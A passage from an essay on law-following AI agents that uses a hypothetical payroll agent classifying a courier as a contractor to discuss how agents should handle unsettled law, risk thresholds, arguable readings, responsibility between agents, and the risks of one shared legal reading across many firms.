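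They also propose that the law impose duties directly on agents without giving them the full rights of legal persons. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, critically examines this part of the proposal and looks for existing legal analogues, such as Spain's entities without legal personality. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) treats the question of status as less urgent, since agents will in practice either comply with the law or violate it, whatever the law calls them. That is true of fraud, but when Pannier's agent labels Tomas a contractor, nobody can yet say whether it has complied with the law or violated it.

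O'Keefe and colleagues leave the question of how an AI agent should handle unclear law to further research, but they compare two approaches. An agent could act on its own best reading of the law, but it might reach a radically unorthodox conclusion and act on it, or conclude that the law has no answer. It could instead act on a forecast of what a court would decide, which ties its conduct to a human institution. American federal judges do something similar when they apply state law and the state's courts have not settled a point. They make an "Erie guess", named after a 1938 case, about how the state's highest court would rule.

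A forecast of how a court will rule has to be based on the legal merits. A federal judge predicting a state court's decision may not factor in that a state judge takes bribes, and an agent may not count on hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon. Forecasting doesn't work for questions that are unlikely to reach a court, including many about the rules that bind the executive branch.

A forecast does not show how much risk of illegality is acceptable. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that agents should avoid every action that might turn out to be unlawful, partly because the law is hard to predict and partly because legal systems need some disobedience to develop. Pannier's agent could use the contractor label under a fixed limit of 50% but not under one of 20%. The threshold B/(A + B) has the advantage of becoming stricter as the harm from a violation grows, as long as *A* includes the harm to everyone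 affected.

Later work has made the choices more explicit but has not settled them. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026) lists decisions that designers have to make, including whose law applies, which method of interpretation the system uses and how much assurance of compliance it must give. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter et al., 2026) asks whether an agent should follow a law's text or its purpose, and notes that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support. An agent that always took the strictest reading would therefore not be neutral, because it might apply rules more aggressively than legislators intended.

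Pannier may prefer an arguable reading to the one its agent thinks most likely. The agent can reasonably act on Pannier's reading if a competent lawyer could openly defend it in court, no authority has rejected it, and anyone who loses by it could still recover their losses. The contractor label passes this test under federal wage law if the agent keeps a record of Tomas's hours. It would probably fail in London, where the UK Supreme Court has rejected much the same argument from Uber. Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a "lower bound", and Pannier is free to treat Tomas better than the least demanding arguable reading requires.

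A good-faith reading is hard to tell from a rationalisation, as O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge. One check is to give a second copy of the model the same facts, but not Pannier's preference, and see whether it rates the contractor reading as much weaker.

Responsibility becomes harder to trace when one agent relies on another. Pannier's payroll agent might take its classification from a software vendor's agent, and each company might assume the other had checked it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that current protocols can show that an agent was technically authorised but not who is legally responsible for it. Until that changes, an agent that passes on a classification should include the record of the reading and of the person who approved it.

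### One reading at many firms

Suppose 1,000 delivery firms hire couriers on Pannier's terms before any court has ruled on those terms. If each firm gets separate advice, perhaps 300 will treat the couriers as employees and 700 as contractors. If all 1,000 use the same payroll agent, and it puts *p* at 0.15, none will treat them as employees. Each firm may be no more likely to be wrong than with separate advice, but if the agent is wrong, all 1,000 will misclassify their couriers.

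The shared reading could then become standard practice. Firms would set their prices based on it, and couriers would see no employer doing anything else. By the time a court heard a case, the contractor reading might look like the natural one, and rejecting it would disrupt a whole industry. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that courts have ways to avoid fixing a meaning too early. A judge can decide a case on narrow grounds, or decline to hear a dispute that is not yet ripe. A payroll agent can't postpone the question in these ways, because it has to fill in the form every month.

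Uniformity also has advantages. Couriers who do the same work would be treated the same, and a developer could correct a shared agent in a day, while correcting 1,000 separate advisers would take much longer. But quick correction also concentrates power. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single trial judge could change how every law-following agent reads a statute, which would spread that judge's mistakes and invite pressure on the courts. They suggest a panel of randomly chosen judges from around the country should hear such disputes first.

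These points rest more on argument than on evidence. No study appears to have followed a model's reading of an open legal category from its first use to a court's ruling. There is better evidence that a single system can repeat an error widely before anyone corrects it. Afane and colleagues recount that an automated unemployment system in Michigan falsely accused more than 20,000 people of fraud. In France, researchers who rewrote the law on family benefits in the programming language Catala found that the benefits office's software departed from the legislature's intent. According to Heydari and Leowald, the discrepancies became visible only when someone formalised the rules.

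Simplified official interpretations of the law also reach people indirectly, through their advisers. When Cauble asked 143 professional tax preparers which sources they would use for a client's question, 85 mentioned informal IRS guidance or the agency's website. This suggests that the interpretations reach clients, but not that preparers treat them as settled law, since most of the preparers said they also checked other sources.

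In Michigan and France, people could eventually show that the software was wrong. When a category is unresolved, nobody can show this until a court rules, so a shared reading could spread without any visible error. Developers could make the shared reading easier to see by publishing how often their agents classify couriers each way. They could also leave the contested setting blank at installation, so that someone at each firm has to choose.
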